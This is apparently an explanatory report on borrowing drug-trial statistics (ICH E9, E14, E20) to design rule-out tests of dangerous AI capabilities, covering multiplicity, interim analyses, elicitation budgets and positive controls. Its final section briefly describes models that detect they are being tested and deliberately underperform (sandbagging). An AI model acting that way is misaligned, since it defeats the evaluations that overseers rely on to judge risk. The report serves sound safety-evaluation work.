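Readers can't always tell from a report what the unit was. Kaur cites the Claude 2 model card, in which Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts had produced a response more harmful than a standard refusal. The 95 percent interval for the share of such prompts is 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 were harmful, so readers can't calculate how often a user would receive a harmful response.

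### What a larger sample cannot fix

A test with no successes tells us about tasks like those in the test. Kaur shows how little it implies about other tasks. If a model can succeed at only one kind of task, and that kind makes up almost none of the test but almost all of real use, the test could run for years without a success while the model succeeded nearly every time in real use.

A less extreme case is easy to calculate. Let $w$ be the share of real targets that are unlike anything in the test, and $u$ the upper limit from a clean result on the rest. The model's real success rate could be as high as

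$$(1-w)u+w$$

If a hacking test leaves out a type of server that makes up 10 percent of real targets, 2,995 clean attempts bring this limit down to 10.1 percent, and three million would bring it down only to 10.0 percent. Only knowledge of what attackers would really do can reduce the unknown part, $w$.

Evaluators have some evidence of the mismatch, but not for attackers' prompts, which matter most. Kaur compared two well-known sets of harmful test prompts with about 9,000 real user queries. By two measures of textual similarity, the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. But most of those users weren't attackers, so the test prompts could still be close to what attackers write. No large public collection of real attack prompts seems to exist for checking this.

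A larger sample doesn't make a surrogate a better measure of the capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) gives multiple-choice questions about making a pathogen as an example of a surrogate. Ten thousand such questions would measure quiz performance precisely without measuring the capability itself. Weak elicitation causes a similar problem, because a model that hasn't been properly prompted or equipped will keep failing however many times the evaluator repeats the test.

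FDA's approach to diabetes drugs suggests a partial solution. In 2008, FDA told sponsors to include older and sicker patients, who were more likely to have heart attacks and would take the drug once it was on sale. Its 2020 draft guidance specifies at least 500 patients with moderate to severe kidney disease, 600 with cardiovascular disease and 600 over the age of 65. Evaluators could set similar minimums for each type of target identified in a threat analysis. Each type needs its own sample, so the total grows quickly. Excluding a 5 percent success rate takes 59 independent servers for one type of server and 354 for six types tested separately.

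## Controlling error across many tests, model versions and interim looks

An evaluator who tests six types of server separately runs six statistical tests, and luck can spoil any of them. Statisticians call this problem multiplicity. If $m$ independent tests each carry a 5 percent risk of a wrong finding, the chance of at least one wrong finding is

$$1-0.95^m$$

which comes to 26 percent for six tests and 40 percent for ten.

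According to FDA's edition of E9, multiplicity can come from several primary variables, from comparing several treatments, or from repeated looks at the data. The preferred remedy is to reduce it, which a sponsor can do by naming one key variable, choosing the most important treatment comparison, or combining a series of readings into one summary, such as the area under their curve. The sponsor lists any remaining multiplicity in the protocol, and the analysis plan gives either a correction or a reason for not making one.

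A sponsor can also combine several measurements into a composite variable, using a formula fixed in advance, as rating scales for arthritis do. This leaves only one test, so the Type I error needs no adjustment. In AI evaluation, composites suit steps that an attacker has to complete in sequence, such as finding a flaw, getting in and copying a file, which together count as a single outcome. An average across different capabilities is a bad composite, because a model that never succeeds in nine areas and succeeds 30 percent of the time in the tenth averages only 3 percent. E9 similarly warns that scores for a drug's overall usefulness could make two drugs look equivalent when one barely works but has fewer side effects.

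When several tests remain, the simplest adjustment is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 percent significance level by the number of tests. With ten tests, each would use a 0.5 percent level. This keeps the chance of any false positive at or below 5 percent, however the tests are correlated. Whether an evaluator should apply the correction depends on what they want to claim.

### When ten tests need no correction

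Under E9, a sponsor with several primary variables must state whether success means an effect on any of them, on some minimum number, or on all. Suppose a developer runs a rule-out test for each of ten capabilities, with a 5 percent risk of false clearance in each, and clears the model only if it passes all ten. A model that is dangerous in just one respect has at most a 5 percent chance of passing the test for that capability, and the other nine tests can't raise its chance of being cleared. The developer therefore doesn't need to correct for running multiple tests. FDA's edition of E9 gives the same rule for trials that must show an effect on every primary variable.

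According to the same passage, sponsors should consider the Type II error and the sample size carefully, because requiring a pass on every test increases one or the other. If each test has 90 percent power and the tests are independent, a harmless model passes all ten only $0.9^{10}$, or 35 percent, of the time. Each test would need about 99 percent power for the model to pass all ten 90 percent of the time. The table shows the consequences for a model with a true success rate of 0.1 percent on every capability, when each threshold is 1 percent.

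| Attempts per capability | Successes allowed | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 74% | 5% |
| 628 | 2 | 97% | 77% |
| 773 | 3 | 99% | 92% |

A developer who added a Bonferroni correction out of habit would make this worse. Each test would need 528 clean attempts instead of 299, and the same harmless model would pass a single test 59 percent of the time rather than 74 percent.

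Suppose instead that the ten tests are meant to raise an alarm. Each starts from the assumption that the model gives no help, and one significant result is enough to hold up a release. If the model gives no help on any of them, the developer still has a 40 percent chance of at least one false alarm. A Bonferroni correction reduces that to 5 percent, but a test with 80 percent power at the 5 percent level has only about 50 percent at the 0.5 percent level, so the developer would miss half of the real dangers of that size. E9 treats missed harms as the greater concern in safety work, so it seems better to leave the tests uncorrected and repeat any that raise an alarm, on fresh tasks and with a larger sample. The chance that at least one false alarm is repeated in the second round is about 2.5 percent. If the second test has 95 percent power, the developer still catches 76 percent of the real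 dangers.

A report that marks each of ten capabilities as cleared or not cleared contains ten separate claims. If a model is at the threshold in all ten, the chance of at least one wrong "cleared" is again 40 percent. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, whose sequential test can reduce the number of attempts needed, also derive Bonferroni and Simes corrections for evaluating several capabilities at once. The Simes method is more lenient. It compares the smallest of ten p-values with 0.5 percent, the next smallest with 1 percent, and so on up to 5 percent. In its basic form, however, it can only reject the assumption that the model is dangerous in *all* ten respects. That does not justify releasing the model, which could still be dangerous in some of them.

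### OpenAI's 2024 study of biological threats

A well-known dispute about correcting for multiple tests concerns OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), which tested whether GPT-4 helps people find dangerous information more than the internet alone does. The researchers recruited 50 biology experts with PhDs and lab experience, and 50 students with at least one university biology course. They randomly assigned half of each group to use only the internet and the other half to use GPT-4 as well. The experts assigned to GPT-4 used a version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students used the standard one.

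Each participant had up to five hours for five written tasks, one for each stage of making a biological threat: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. Specialists at the firm Gryphon Scientific designed the tasks and scored the answers from 1 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and innovation, without knowing who had used GPT-4. The researchers also recorded how long each task took and how difficult participants found it.

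| Mean gain with GPT-4 | Experts | Students |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.88 points | 0.25 points |
| Completeness | 0.82 points | 0.41 points |

OpenAI ran a one-sided test for every measure, task and group, and applied a Bonferroni correction. None of the differences was significant, and the company concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift" in accuracy. It did not state how many tests it had corrected for. Five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 tests, each with a significance level of 0.1 percent. With 25 people in each arm, an effect that an uncorrected test would detect 80 percent of the time would then be detected only about a quarter of the time.

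The researchers added in a footnote that if they had assessed only total accuracy, and so had not corrected for multiple comparisons, "this difference would be statistically significant". Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, focused on this footnote in a critique. He argued that the Bonferroni correction is meant for studies with many unrelated tests and no clear hypothesis, whereas this study had one obvious question, whether the model makes people more accurate. In his view, a needless correction had hidden a real effect. He called for a larger group of experts and a single preregistered test with no correction.

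Marcus is right about the design, because E9 would have required no correction if OpenAI had named total accuracy among experts as its primary variable and made the other comparisons secondary. But the report mentions no such choice, and E9 almost always rules out redefining the primary variable after seeing the scores. The uncorrected result is therefore a good reason to run another study, but only weak confirmatory evidence.

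Marcus's other evidence is less convincing. More experts scored at least 8 out of 10 with GPT-4 than without it on all five tasks, which Marcus compared to five coins all landing the same way, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same people did all five tasks, so if the GPT-4 arm had slightly better experts by chance, it would tend to do better on all of them. On the formulation task, 4 of 25 experts reached that score with GPT-4, compared with 1 of 25 without it. Marcus described this as a fourfold difference, but a one-sided Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.17.

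Walsh (2024) reported in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the results would have been significant without the correction. This is a broader claim than the one in the footnote, which covers only total accuracy. Walsh also objected that the scoring gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later ones, so they could score about the same as someone who knew nothing. That may be realistic for an attacker, but it discards information that a study of 100 people could have used.

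The argument about significance also didn't address whether the uplift was small enough for release. Even the uncorrected test can only provide evidence that there is some uplift. To show that the uplift was small, OpenAI would have needed to set a margin, the largest uplift it would accept, and find a confidence interval below it. If the footnote refers to the experts and the result was only just significant, the interval would have run from about zero to 1.8 points, and nobody had decided whether 1.8 points was acceptable. OpenAI acknowledged that it didn't know what size of effect would be meaningful, that the sample could reveal only very large effects, and that missing a real risk might be far more harmful than a false positive.

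OpenAI has since become more precautionary. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) reported that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach its high-risk class for biology. OpenAI then put ChatGPT Agent in that class, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Risky Business* describes. In *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology*, OpenAI rejected waiting for a biological attack before deciding how strong its safeguards should be. The burden of proof has also changed. The 2024 study looked for proof of uplift, but in August 2026 OpenAI paused some of its work on Astra because it could not rule the danger out.

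### Looking at the results before the end

A drug trial can run for years, and a sponsor may want to know halfway through whether the drug works. Each interim look adds another chance of a false positive. If the sponsor tests a useless drug at the 5 percent level at five evenly spaced points and stops at the first significant result, the Type I error rate rises to about 14 percent. E9 therefore requires sponsors to plan interim analyses in advance and keep the overall Type I error rate under control.

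Error spending is one way to do this. The sponsor treats the 5 percent as a budget and decides how much of it the trial may use by the time a fraction $t$ of the data is in. A common choice for a one-sided test is

$$\alpha(t)=2-2\Phi\left(\frac{1.96}{\sqrt t}\right)$$

which allows 0.01 percent after a quarter of the data, 0.6 percent after half, 2.4 percent after three quarters and 5 percent at the end. Only an extraordinary result can stop the trial early, and the final test is almost as easy to pass as it would have been without the looks.

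This schedule can be very strict for a rule-out test. An evaluator who plans 600 attempts against a 1 percent threshold couldn't clear the model after 300, even if every attempt had failed. A model at the threshold would fail 300 times in a row 4.9 percent of the time, which is more than the schedule allows at that point. To clear the model then, the evaluator would have to use more of the error budget early, which makes the final test harder to pass.

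Stopping an evaluation because the model appears dangerous should take less evidence than stopping early to clear it. According to FDA's edition of E9, sponsors generally demand more evidence to stop a trial for efficacy than for safety. Clearing a model early corresponds to stopping for efficacy, so it needs the strict boundary. Stopping without clearing the model can't cause a false clearance. If the plan allows the model two successes, for example, the evaluator can stop at the third, because the model can no longer pass.

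In many drug trials, an independent data monitoring committee reviews the interim results so that the sponsor doesn't have to. The committee, which includes clinical scientists and a statistician, recommends whether to continue, change or end the trial. The investigators learn only the decision, because a doctor who knows the drug is doing badly may enrol different patients or treat them differently. The committee follows written procedures and keeps records of every meeting, including the interim results, for review after the trial. If people from the sponsor sit on the committee, the procedures must define their role, including whether they can vote.

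Poor interim results won't discourage an AI agent, but staff who see the scores might loosen the grading, cut the token budget, or train the model on the kind of task it has just solved. A committee that kept the interim scores from staff would prevent this, and its minutes would record the number of interim looks. A short benchmark run hardly justifies a committee, since the evaluator can wait a day for the results. A committee is much easier to justify for studies with human participants and for long evaluations that could delay a release.

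### Re-runs, checkpoints and prompt variants

AI evaluations are easy to rerun, so evaluators face forms of multiplicity that drug companies mostly don't. Suppose a model is exactly at the threshold and fails its rule-out test. The developer finds a fault in the set-up, fixes it and runs the test again. If each run has a 5 percent chance of falsely clearing the model, the chance of at least one false clearance is 14 percent in three runs and 23 percent in five.

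The faults are often real, which makes the problem harder to see. Somebody checks for leaked answers when a model succeeds more often than the developer hoped, but nobody may check for broken tools when it never succeeds. A blind review of every run can correct for this imbalance. The evaluator can also plan for a second run and allot half of the permitted 5 percent risk of false clearance to each. For a 1 percent threshold, clearance then requires 368 attempts without a success in at least one run, instead of 299 in a single run, and the total risk stays below 5 percent.

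Selective reporting increases error in the same way as repeated testing, but readers see only the run that passed. E9 requires a trial report to account for every patient who entered the trial, including those left out of the analysis, and to explain any unplanned interim analysis. An AI report can likewise list every run the evaluator started and give the reason for each exclusion.

Whether a correction is needed depends on how the developer chooses which checkpoint, or snapshot saved during training, to release. If the developer tests eight checkpoints, all at the threshold, and releases whichever one passes, the chance that at least one passes is about 34 percent when the tests are independent. If the developer instead tests the eight only for information and then runs a new test on the release version, no correction is needed, because only that last test can clear the model. The developer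 shouldn't pool the earlier results with it, because the model has changed since then.

New generations of a model are more like new drugs. Sponsors control the error rate within each trial, so a company with twenty drugs doesn't divide its 5 percent by twenty. The same convention seems reasonable for models, but an authority should know that if twenty models a year were exactly at the threshold, about one would pass.

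Testing a model with several prompt and tool variants can raise or lower the risk of false clearance, depending on how the results are combined, so readers need to know the combining rule as well as the number of variants. If an evaluator tries twenty variants and clears the model only if it passes with every one, that is the "all" rule, and the extra variants can't increase the risk. A developer who tries twenty and reports only the lowest score is using the "any" rule, under which a model at the threshold could pass up to 64 percent of the time.

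### What ICH E20 would let an evaluator change midway

ICH has been writing a guideline on planned changes during a trial. FDA's *E20 Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) contains the draft that ICH endorsed for consultation in June 2025, and FDA lists it as not for implementation. According to Swissmedic, the only new final guideline ICH adopted at its June 2026 meeting was an annex on good clinical practice. ICH met again in November and announced that it had adopted a guideline on stability testing, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society's *Final ICH Q1 stability testing guideline expected to be released soon*. E20 is therefore best treated as a draft for now.

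*EU pharmaceutical groups suggest fixes to ICH E20 guideline* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that drug companies generally praised the draft guideline but disliked having to justify an adaptive design more thoroughly than a fixed one. Comments published by EMA also included requests for ICH to recognise more advanced designs, such as platform trials, which test several treatments under one protocol.

Under the draft, a design is adaptive if the protocol sets out possible changes before the trial begins and whether they are made depends on an interim analysis. The draft covers five kinds of change, which translate fairly easily to capability tests.

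| Change in a drug trial | Possible version in a capability test | What the evaluator fixes beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Stop early | Clear the model early, or stop when it can no longer pass | Timing of the looks and the error spent at each |
| Change the sample size | Add tasks if results vary more than expected | Minimum, maximum and the rule for adding |
| Select a treatment | Try three sets of tools and continue with the strongest | All three sets and how to choose |
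| Select a population | Continue with the type of server the model attacks best | Every type that could be chosen |
| Change how participants are allocated | Assign more of the later participants to one arm | The allocation rule |

Ordinary analysis methods can fail after such changes. According to FDA, the Type I error rate can more than double if a sponsor adjusts the sample size based on the estimated effect and then analyses the trial without accounting for the adjustment. Choosing the treatment that looks best halfway through also tends to exaggerate its effect, just as choosing the best of twenty prompts exaggerates a model's score. In a rule-out test, an exaggerated score errs on the side of safety.

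The draft is less strict about stopping for futility, when a trial looks unlikely to succeed. It recommends rules that the sponsor may override, because continuing doesn't raise the Type I error rate if the final test's threshold for success wasn't loosened to account for the futility rule. An evaluator could likewise keep testing a model that seems likely to fail, as long as the passing criterion stays the same.

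E20 does not cover unplanned changes, even those a monitoring committee proposes after a surprising result. It also advises sponsors to keep adaptations few and simple, and not to use them to replace exploratory trials. An evaluator who followed E20 could add tasks halfway through under a rule written in advance, but couldn't cite E20 to justify raising the threshold after a bad interim result.

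## Setting and demonstrating elicitation effort

E9 warns that careless work makes a noninferiority trial easier to pass. FDA's edition adds that these trials have no built-in measure of their validity unless the sponsor includes a placebo or several doses. Unlike a trial that finds a difference, a trial that finds none may have been unable to detect one.

In a capability test, the equivalent of careless work is weak elicitation, which means putting too little effort into the prompts, tools, training and computing budget that bring out the most a model can do. Suppose an agent attacks 200 practice servers, with a limit of 2 million tokens per attempt, and breaks into 10. Its success rate is 5 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2.4 to 9 percent, so it passes a test that requires a rate below 15 percent. But AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a post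 from March 2026, warns that a model with 5 percent success at 2 million tokens might reach 30 percent at 50 million. The confidence interval doesn't account for this because it applies only to the agent's success rate with the 2 million token limit.

### What more effort buys

Evaluators can rewrite the prompt, raise the token limit, give the model a command line or a web browser, let it try several times, or have several copies criticise one another's work. With the developer's help, they can also fine-tune the model (train it further on similar tasks) or use a version that doesn't refuse. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance about as much as using five to twenty times as much computing power in training.

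The best recent measurements concern the token budget. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested six models from Anthropic and OpenAI on five benchmarks. It raised the token budgets, let the models summarise their earlier work when their context windows filled up, and allowed repeated answers.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Enlarged budget | Average gain |
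|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software repairs) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

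The gains varied a lot between models, and the FrontierMath figure rests on only twelve problems. The size of a gain also depends on the number of tokens it is measured from. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a later summary of the same research programme, reports a gain of about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks. This figure differs from those in the table because it is measured from 1 million tokens, while those in the table are measured from 7.3 and 16 million. A gain from elicitation is hard to interpret without its baseline, just as a drug's effect is hard to interpret without knowing what the control group took.

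None of these benchmarks tests a dangerous capability, but AISI's private hacking tasks come close, and the token budget greatly affects results on them. Models solved about 8 percent of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 to 50 million tokens. No model finished The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with a budget under 30 million tokens. AISI also estimates time horizons, here the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes 80 percent of the time. For the most capable models, raising the budget from 2.5 to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14.

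Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones did. The trend in time horizons over the past year was about 60 percent steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. An evaluator who uses the same modest token budget every year to keep results comparable will therefore underestimate the capabilities of each new model by more than those of the last.

Reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts, can matter as much. *Claw-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for agents, compared low and high settings on 161 general tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score rose from 32.3 to 55.9 percent, while GPT-5.4's rose only from 57.8 to 60.2 percent and was slightly higher still on the medium setting. One model's gain was therefore a poor guide to the other's.

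Whether to give the model feedback is another hidden choice. On Humanity's Last Exam, letting models answer repeatedly raised scores by 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told them whether each answer was right, and by 9 points when they didn't. A hacking test should provide this feedback because real attackers usually get it immediately, but providing it in a biology test would make the problem easier than real laboratory work.

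More effort doesn't always help. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) reports on a model that hit its token limit in about 81 percent of its failed attempts at the hacking benchmark Cybench, but hardly improved when the limit was raised substantially. In *Beyond Success Rate*, success on the same benchmark did rise with spending, while on a set of defensive security tasks the more expensive runs didn't necessarily do better. The need for a large budget therefore doesn't depend on the benchmark alone, and evaluators have to check it for each model.

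Repeating only the runs that the token limit cut short takes little compute and shows whether the limit held back their results. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), which tests whether agents can package their abilities as cheap software, repeated 21 runs that had used up their 5 million tokens. It still told the agents about the limit but no longer enforced it. Some results improved substantially and others didn't, so the limit partly explained the failures.

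### Knowing when to stop

An agent's success rate can be plotted against its token budget, on a scale where each step doubles the budget. At the smallest budgets, the agent has barely read the files on the server, and the curve is near zero. The curve then climbs, and in AISI's hacking tests each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. It may eventually flatten, when the agent has solved everything it can or has started repeating itself. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a study of seven models on long simulated attacks, found no flattening within the budgets it covered.

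If the model's score rises from 5 percent at 2 million tokens to 30 percent at 50 million, in a straight line on a logarithmic token scale, each doubling of the budget adds about 5.4 points and the model crosses the 15 percent threshold at roughly 7 million tokens. A developer could therefore decide whether the model crosses the threshold by setting the token budget, without changing the endpoint, the threshold or the analysis plan. For this reason, the evaluation needs a stopping rule written down before the test.

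McFadyen and colleagues use a numerical one. Write $y(b)$ for the score, in percentage points, at budget $b$, and $c$ for the largest budget tested. The growth at the end of the curve is

$$g=\frac{y(c)-y(c/2)}{\log_{10}2}$$

and they call the growth weak if $g$ is below 1, meaning less than one point for a tenfold increase in budget. The last doubling must then have added less than 0.3 points. By this rule all ten models were still improving on AISI's 71 short hacking tasks at 50 million tokens, whereas all six had levelled off on HealthBench within its usual budget.

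The rule is presented as a convention for describing curves, and it would be fragile as a condition for clearing a model. With five runs at each of 71 tasks, one success adds 0.28 percentage points, so a curve still counts as a plateau after one late success but not after two. Even with no late successes in the final doubling, 355 runs are too few to exclude a gain of 0.3 percentage points with 95 percent confidence. That would take about 1,000 independent runs without a late success.

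A worse problem arises when an agent never succeeds. Its curve is flat at zero and passes any plateau test at any budget, including one far too small to finish the task. (A curve can also flatten at the top because the test has run out of hard tasks. UK AISI reports that two recent models solved nearly all the longest tasks in its short hacking suite even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens.)

When an agent's score stays flat at zero, evaluators have two options. They can score partial progress, as AISI does by dividing The Last Ones into 32 steps, and check whether the agent is still advancing when its tokens run out. Or they can set a minimum budget based on the length of the task. AISI found that the number of tokens an agent needs grows roughly in proportion to the time a skilled person would take. A one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, a one-hour task millions, and a one-week task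 billions. The variation around that trend is large, and AISI has checked it only for hacking and software tasks, but it is enough to show that the result of a 20-hour task with a limit of 2.5 million tokens mostly reflects the limit rather than the agent's ability.

AISI is working on what it calls "minimum informative budgets", which it would find by checking whether larger budgets still let a model solve harder tasks. Irregular, a security company that worked with AISI on the March results, instead proposes using the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This should fall at first as the budget grows, then rise once the extra tokens go mostly to runs that won't succeed. The evaluator could set the budget where the cost per success is lowest.

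Cost per success is a good measure of what an attack would cost, but a poor stopping rule for a safety test. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 percent of runs with a budget of 2 million tokens per run, and in 30 percent with a budget of 50 million. At the smaller budget, each success takes at most 40 million tokens. At the larger one, if failed runs use their full budget, they alone use at least 117 million tokens per success. Irregular's rule would favour the smaller budget, and the reported success rate would be 5 percent. But an attacker with one particular target may be willing to use three times as many tokens per success for a better chance of succeeding.

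Evaluators also have to choose between one long attempt and several short ones. McFadyen and colleagues found that, for the same total number of tokens, ten short attempts scored 19 points higher than one long attempt on Humanity's Last Exam but only 3 points higher on FrontierMath, where some of the newest models did worse when the budget was split. Testing both in the pilot and using whichever scores higher seems safest, since an attacker can do the same.

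### Protocols for trying hard enough

Until recently, AISI's teams elicited models in different ways, which made it hard to compare results or learn from them. Over two months, its Science of Evaluation team wrote a common checklist. Under it, researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis, run a pilot and keep the data for tuning separate from the data for testing. They fix obvious failures, such as an agent that misuses its tools, and work through the known prompting techniques. They also report experiments that didn't improve performance, so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI admits that part of this work is craft, and treats the more intuitive advice as provisional.

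The checklist also relates effort to the attacker. A criminal gang may lack the skill to build a multi-agent system that a government laboratory would put together in a week, so the same model can be a different threat in different hands. (Novices often get less out of a model than it can give, which is a question for trials with human participants.)

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of ten governments' institutes, published more detailed advice in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The paper recommends dividing the test items into a handful for free exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning prompts and settings, and 20 to 30 percent that nobody looks at until the final run. It also recommends logging every change tried, with the reason and the effect, and reporting the reasoning effort, the company serving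 the model, and whether safeguards were on.

Keeping the sets apart prevents the luck of the best prompt from inflating the final score. However, the suggested shares suit a comparison of two chatbots better than a rule-out test. With 100 tasks, only 20 to 30 would remain for the final run. If the model failed them all, the evaluator could exclude success rates above about 14 percent with 20 tasks, or 10 percent with 30. Ruling out 5 percent takes 59 tasks, which at those shares means writing 197 to 295 tasks. A footnote in the document calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more. For a rule-out test, the evaluator should first reserve as many tasks as the sample-size calculation requires and then tune on the rest.

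*Frontier Capability Assessments*, from the AI developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, also treats proper elicitation as a condition of a valid result. It recommends checking whether a low score comes from limited ability, refusals or deliberate underperformance, and notes that testing an early version of a model before fine-tuning may not be very informative. The forum wants evaluators to apply prompting techniques consistently when they compare a new model with an older one. The International Network is more cautious about consistent prompting. It says graders should always use the same criteria, but a prompt that suits one model may reveal little about what another can do. To support a claim that a capability is absent, evaluators should give each model the prompt that works best for it.

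Neither document gives a number for how much effort is enough. Disclosing the effort used would at least let readers judge whether it was enough, but AISI wrote in March 2026 that only some organisations reported their limits on tokens, turns, time and cost, and not consistently. McFadyen and colleagues had to estimate the usual token budgets for two of their five benchmarks from limits on time or turns. OpenAI's August safety statement on Astra gave no budget.

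Elicitation can also fail in practice even when the effort is recorded, so somebody has to read what the agents did. In AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, researchers checked 6,390 transcripts from its safety tests for faults such as refusals and broken tools, which can cause a capable model to score zero.

### How a heart study proves that it could have seen an effect

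These protocols are meant to secure what ICH's guideline E10, on the choice of control groups, calls assay sensitivity. FDA's edition defines this as a trial's ability to distinguish an effective treatment from a less effective or ineffective one. The sponsor of a noninferiority trial normally argues for assay sensitivity indirectly, by showing that similar trials in the past regularly detected the established drug's effect and that it ran the new trial equally well. E10 points out that nobody can fully judge how well a trial was run until it is over.

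The thorough QT study is a kind of drug study that demonstrates its sensitivity directly. The QT interval is the time on an electrocardiogram (ECG) from the start of the signal that makes the heart's main chambers contract to the end of their electrical recovery. Some drugs for unrelated conditions lengthen it, which makes a dangerous heart rhythm called torsade de pointes more likely and can lead to sudden death. Several drugs have left the market for this reason. FDA's *E14 Clinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation and Proarrhythmic Potential* (2005), the American edition of an ICH guideline, therefore asks sponsors to test for the effect in a dedicated thorough QT study, usually in healthy volunteers.

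The thorough QT study is a rule-out test. Drugs that lengthen the QT interval by around 5 milliseconds or less don't appear to cause torsade. The company corrects the interval for heart rate, measures the difference from placebo at several times after each dose, and takes the largest difference. The upper end of the one-sided 95 percent confidence interval for that difference has to be below 10 milliseconds. If a drug fails, the company has to monitor hearts more closely in its later trials, but the drug isn't banned or declared dangerous.

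According to *Cardiac Safety Investigations* (2015), the study usually has four groups. One takes the drug at its normal dose, one takes a higher dose, one takes a placebo, and one takes moxifloxacin, an antibiotic known to lengthen the QT interval slightly.

The high dose covers patients who can end up with far more of the drug in their blood than the labeled dose normally produces, such as those with failing kidneys or those taking a second drug that blocks the breakdown of the first. E14 recommends testing at "substantial multiples" of the highest expected exposure if volunteers can tolerate it.

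Moxifloxacin is the positive control, and it can reveal insensitive measurement, which the confidence interval cannot. Noisy measurements widen the interval and make the drug more likely to fail. An estimated effect of 3 milliseconds with a standard error of 2 has an upper limit of 6.3 and passes, while the same estimate with a standard error of 5 has an upper limit of 11.2 and fails. But if the ECG readers consistently stop measuring too early, a true effect of 12 milliseconds might show up as 3 with a narrow interval. The measured effect of moxifloxacin would then shrink too, which would reveal the problem.

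The control's effect has to be statistically distinguishable from zero, and the study has to be able to detect an effect of about 5 milliseconds. A control that lengthened the interval by 30 milliseconds would prove only that the study can detect an effect that large. The size and timing of the control's effect should also be close to what earlier studies found.

ICH approved a revision in August 2026, which FDA published as *E14 and S7B Clinical and Nonclinical Evaluation of QT/QTc Interval Prolongation* (2026). The revision keeps the 10-millisecond limit. It lets companies base the decision on a model of how the effect changes with the amount of drug in the blood, using data from other early trials, if the ECGs are as good as those in a dedicated study. Companies may then omit the positive control if they have tested a sufficient multiple, commonly twice, of the exposure that an unlucky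 patient would reach. They may also omit it if they reached that exposure, had a good reason for not going higher, and have laboratory and animal data that indicate low risk.

When a full study isn't feasible and a company has neither a positive control nor reassuring laboratory data, FDA says it is reluctant to conclude that the drug has no effect. It still accepts that an upper limit below 10 milliseconds makes a true effect of 20 milliseconds unlikely. AI evaluators could do the same. A test of uncertain sensitivity can support a weaker claim, and the report should make that claim instead.

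### Overdoses and positive controls for AI

Most of the design carries over to the hacking test.

| Thorough QT study | Purpose | Hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Upper limit below 10 milliseconds | Excludes an effect that matters | Upper limit below the threshold success rate |
| Dose above the normal one | Covers unusually high exposure | Budget above what attackers are likely to spend |
| Moxifloxacin | Proves that a small effect would have shown | A model or planted task with a known success rate |
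| Placebo | Shows what happens without the drug | Servers with the flaw repaired, where any "success" means a leak or a scoring fault |
| ECG readers who don't know who took what | Keeps expectations out of the measurements | Graders who don't know which model they are scoring |

Many capability tests probably use less than the normal dose. In AISI's test, runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. An attacker with $1,000 to spend on one target could afford at least 16 such runs, or a single run many times as long. Epoch AI's MirrorCode test, in which models rebuild existing programs from scratch, has already used up to a billion tokens in a run. If the attackers in the threat analysis have $1,000 per target, a test at twice the expected exposure needs $2,000 per target. That is affordable for 59 servers, at $118,000, but much less so for 2,995,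 at $5.99 million.

A high token budget can't replace the positive control, although the 2026 revision lets drug companies make a similar substitution with a high dose. A larger dose produces a larger effect, which is easier to detect with standard ECG equipment. But an agent whose command line doesn't work will fail however many tokens it has, and evaluators often build their test environments from scratch.

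The control should be about as hard as the capability being tested. Suppose a fault in the set-up halves every model's success rate. A model with a true success rate at the 1 percent threshold would then succeed 0.5 percent of the time, and its chance of passing a test that requires no successes in 299 attempts would rise from 5 to 22 percent. An older model that usually breaks into 10 percent of these servers would reveal the fault, because it would succeed about 15 times in 300 attempts instead of 30. A planted task that any model can solve in a minute would show that the command line works, but not that the budget is large enough for a long attack. E14 also suggests taking the control from the drug's own class when that class is known to affect the QT interval. The natural equivalent would be an earlier model from the same developer.

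For some capabilities, no positive control exists yet. If no model has ever designed a novel pathogen, no model can be used to show that the test would detect that ability. Human experts can take the test with the same tools, which checks that the tasks are solvable and the scoring works, but not whether the prompts suit a model. When there is no positive control, the cautious wording in E14 is the right precedent.

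### Models that hold back

Unlike a drug, a model may pick up cues that it is being tested and behave differently, or may deliberately underperform, which developers call sandbagging. The International Network advises evaluators to report any remarks a model makes about being tested and to discuss how these affect the result. It adds that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it, and that measuring this unspoken awareness is an open research problem.

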